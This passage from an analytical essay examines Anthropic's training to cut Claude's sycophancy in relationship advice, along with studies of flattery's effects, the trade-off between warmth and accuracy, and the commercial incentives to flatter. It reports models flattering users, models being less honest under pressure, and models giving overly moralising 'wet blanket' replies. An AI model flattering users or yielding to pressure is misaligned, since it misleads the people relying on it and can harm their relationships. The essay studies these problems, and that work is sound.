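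An automated grader then measured sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas no more than they deserved and spoke frankly. It rated Claude sycophantic in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic decided to work on relationships because that topic had the most sycophantic conversations. Anthropic's percentages imply that about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic conversations were about relationships, and that the rate across all other topics was only about 7%.

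The 25% isn't comparable with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found for Reddit disputes, because their sample included only writers whom the community had judged to be in the wrong. Many people who ask Claude about a partner are presumably in the right, and agreeing with them isn't flattery. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was given only the user's account, so it couldn't determine who was right. Anthropic's staff checked a small subset of the grades by hand.

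### Why relationships are harder

Anthropic suggests two causes of Claude's sycophancy in conversations about relationships. First, people pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Second, Claude gets only one side of the story. Anthropic thinks training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for the model to stay neutral under these conditions.

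Pushback explains very little of the gap by itself. If it raised the rate by nine percentage points whatever the topic, the extra pushback in relationship conversations would add only about half a point (0.06 × 9), but the rate for relationships was about 18 points higher than for the other topics. Pushback might have a much larger effect in arguments about a partner, but the published figures don't show that. Part of the link between pushback and the rate also comes from how the rate is measured, since a chatbot can only fail to hold its position if somebody challenges it.

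One-sided accounts are therefore probably the more important cause. In some conversations Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong. In others it helped people interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest because they asked.

### How Anthropic changed the training

Anthropic first identified the ways people pushed Claude into sycophancy, such as criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It used these patterns to invent conversations about relationships. For each one, Claude produced two replies, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed Anthropic's constitution, a public document on how Claude should behave. Training presumably then made replies like the higher-graded one more likely.

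In this part of the training, the user is invented and the grader works from written principles, so pleasing the user does not raise a reply's score. By contrast, OpenAI's flattering April update had given weight to users' ratings. Anthropic's method is also much cheaper than asking 170 clinicians to write and rate replies. But a grader that is a copy of Claude may share the trained model's blind spots and approve its mistakes.

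Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations that people had shared through a feedback button and in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model the first part of each conversation as if the model had written the earlier replies itself, then graded what it wrote next. This technique, called prefilling, makes the test hard because models tend to stay consistent with their earlier replies. In the woman's case, the new model might start from a transcript in which it appeared to have called her partner a manipulator, and it would have to back down from that claim.

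Anthropic trained two models this way, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It found that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. The rate also fell across personal guidance as a whole, which suggests that the effect of the training extended beyond relationship advice. In one example, someone asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from their writing. The older Sonnet 4.6 flattered them, while Mythos Preview replied that it had too little information to judge.

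The improvement is probably real, but its size and cause are uncertain. Anthropic chose conversations in which earlier models had failed, which can exaggerate a new model's progress, as with OpenAI's hard cases. People who press a feedback button also may not be typical users. Anthropic says it can't tell how much the relationship training contributed, because so much else changes between models. It could find out by training two copies of a model, one with the invented conversations and one without. The halving was measured only on this deliberately difficult test, so it doesn't mean that the rate in everyday use has fallen from 25% to 12.5%.

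Results for later models are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report from June, describes much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 and much less drift in the model's character over long conversations. But people who tried the model before release found it cooler and more reserved in personal conversations. It also gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, Anthropic's term for ones that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In July Anthropic reported that Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of user wellbeing.

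Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent ones. The pressure came from written instructions to assert something false, such as an app developer might give, rather than from upset users. This finding therefore matters more for apps built on Claude than for people who ask Claude directly. Neither the June nor the September report has a section on personal guidance, so the halved rate is hard to track in later models.

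### What would change for the woman with the quarrel

Suppose the woman asks whether to leave her partner, and Claude replies that it can't tell from one evening. She answers that Claude doesn't know him and lists five more things he has done. An older model might agree that he is controlling and that she should leave. Opus 4.7 should be more likely to keep its original answer.

It may also make better use of what she said earlier. In another of Anthropic's examples, someone asked whether their texts were clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 explained that the texts weren't clingy, but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. In the woman's case, it might notice that she has twice mentioned being frightened, even though all her questions have been about the phone.

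This kind of training could also make Claude too sceptical. Anthropic's example of an overconfident verdict is agreeing that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them when Claude has heard only one side. Avoiding such verdicts is usually right, but people who are being abused also give detailed, one-sided accounts, and they may object strongly when someone seems to doubt them. A model that has learned to resist such messages might treat a woman's report that her partner blocks a doorway as part of an ordinary disagreement. A domestic abuse helpline would take that report seriously, even though it would also have only her account.

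A good reply would ask about her safety without judging his character. A sycophancy score can't show whether Claude does this, because a reply that ignored the doorway could still score perfectly for not flattering her. The grader in training applies the whole constitution, which may help, but Anthropic's study doesn't report how often Claude misses signs of abuse.

### Whether less flattery helps people

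Reducing sycophancy is worthwhile only if sycophancy does harm. The strongest evidence of harm comes from three experiments by Cheng and colleagues with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and then read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the Reddit readers. The third experiment was the live conversations about people's own conflicts.

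The table shows the effect of the sycophantic reply, compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a friendly or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own dispute, in a live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

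The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, perhaps because people already have firm views about their own quarrels. Cheng and colleagues also analysed messages that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. After the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after the sycophantic one. These messages are closer to real behaviour than ratings are, although it is easier to write an apology for a study than to apologise to the person.

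These experiments compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. So they can't show whether the flattery made people more stubborn or the criticism made them more contrite. Ibrahim and colleagues, a team that includes Cheng, later built a neutral chatbot by using a second model to remove validating language from a chatbot's replies. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot.

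This is the most direct challenge to the earlier findings. The two studies measured slightly different things, so both findings could be right, but criticism may account for much of the effect that Cheng's team found. The three-week study by Ibrahim's team did find that users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social contact than users of the neutral one, but the gap was small, 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional wellbeing was no different.

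By a rough calculation, Anthropic's training might raise users' average willingness to make amends by about 0.06 points on the seven-point scale (0.125 × 0.49). This assumes that the share of sycophantic relationship conversations really did fall from 25% to 12.5%, and that each improved conversation had the effect that Cheng's team measured in live chats. The average rise is tiny, and it would be smaller still if the new replies were neutral rather than critical. But the whole benefit would fall on one relationship conversation in eight, including some about marriages, and in those conversations willingness would rise by an average of 0.49 points.

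It would be easier to warn people about a sycophantic model than to change it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such warnings with 2,610 people, who all discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no notice, and some saw a banner stating only that the chatbot was AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and some of these warnings also mentioned harm to relationships and wellbeing.

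The stronger warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The trial could have missed a very small effect, and since everyone got the sycophantic chatbot, it doesn't repeat Cheng's main comparison. But it is much better evidence on disclaimers than Todkar's small study, and it supports retraining. The researchers recommend improving models' behaviour, for example by having them ask questions before validating the user's view.

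### The trade-off between warmth and accuracy

Sonnet 5 became both less sycophantic and cooler in tone, and the two changes may be connected. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of making models warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and asked the original and warmer versions questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

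The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. Requests for personal advice often combine the two, because the person asking is upset and has already decided what happened.

The researchers also trained three of the models on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a cold style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself probably hadn't caused the problem. Nearly all the warm models scored about the same as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company that ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

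Most of this evidence concerns factual questions, although Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. Large companies may use more sophisticated training that avoids some of these effects. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that warmth training also made models easier to trick into harmful replies. Cheung and Yang asked whether this was unavoidable or came from the choice of training examples. They reported better results across four models when they instead paired messages from disagreeable users with warm, calming replies.

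Anthropic's invented training conversations also include difficult users, so a similar approach might let Claude stay kind without giving in. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, which suggests that the tone is not harmful in itself. It becomes a problem if a model learns to agree with people as part of sounding friendly.

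A cold chatbot has costs too, because distressed users may leave it for a companion app that is warmer and has weaker safeguards.

### The commercial incentive to flatter

Flattery can benefit chatbot companies by making people want to keep using their products. People who had the sycophantic version in Cheng's live experiment were 13% more willing to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Anthropic found something similar when it analyzed 1.5 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. In rare cases, Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people had at first rated the conversations positively.

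Cheng and colleagues argue that the market is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself. They suggest that regulators require sycophancy audits before a model is released.

People do not always want more flattery. Nearly half of the 500 chose the neutral or the challenging chatbot, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites several studies in which more agreement did not always bring more trust. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate replies to personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. In most conditions, replies seemed less warm once they became sycophantic, but in conflicts about personal relationships, perceived warmth rose again at the most flattering level. The incentive to flatter may therefore be strongest for relationship advice, where Anthropic found the most sycophancy.

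Because of this incentive, it matters that Anthropic grades its own model. Outsiders could grade it with a questionnaire such as the one in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which participants used to clearly distinguish chatbots designed to be more or less sycophantic. The raters should probably have no stake in the dispute the chatbot is asked about, because participants in Cheng's experiments often described a sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view.

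Even accurate grades would measure only Claude's answers, not what happened to the people who got them. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would otherwise have asked. In its sample, 22% of people mentioned looking for support elsewhere, and some said they were using AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. The company hopes to interview users after they receive guidance. Those interviews would reveal more if Anthropic combined them with a staggered release like the one in the helpline trial.

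Other developers could copy Anthropic's method, but they don't have to. Even New York's new ban on flattery doesn't cover most adults. If the woman dislikes Claude's answer, she can paste the same message into another chatbot, whose developer may have decided that agreeing with users is better for business.
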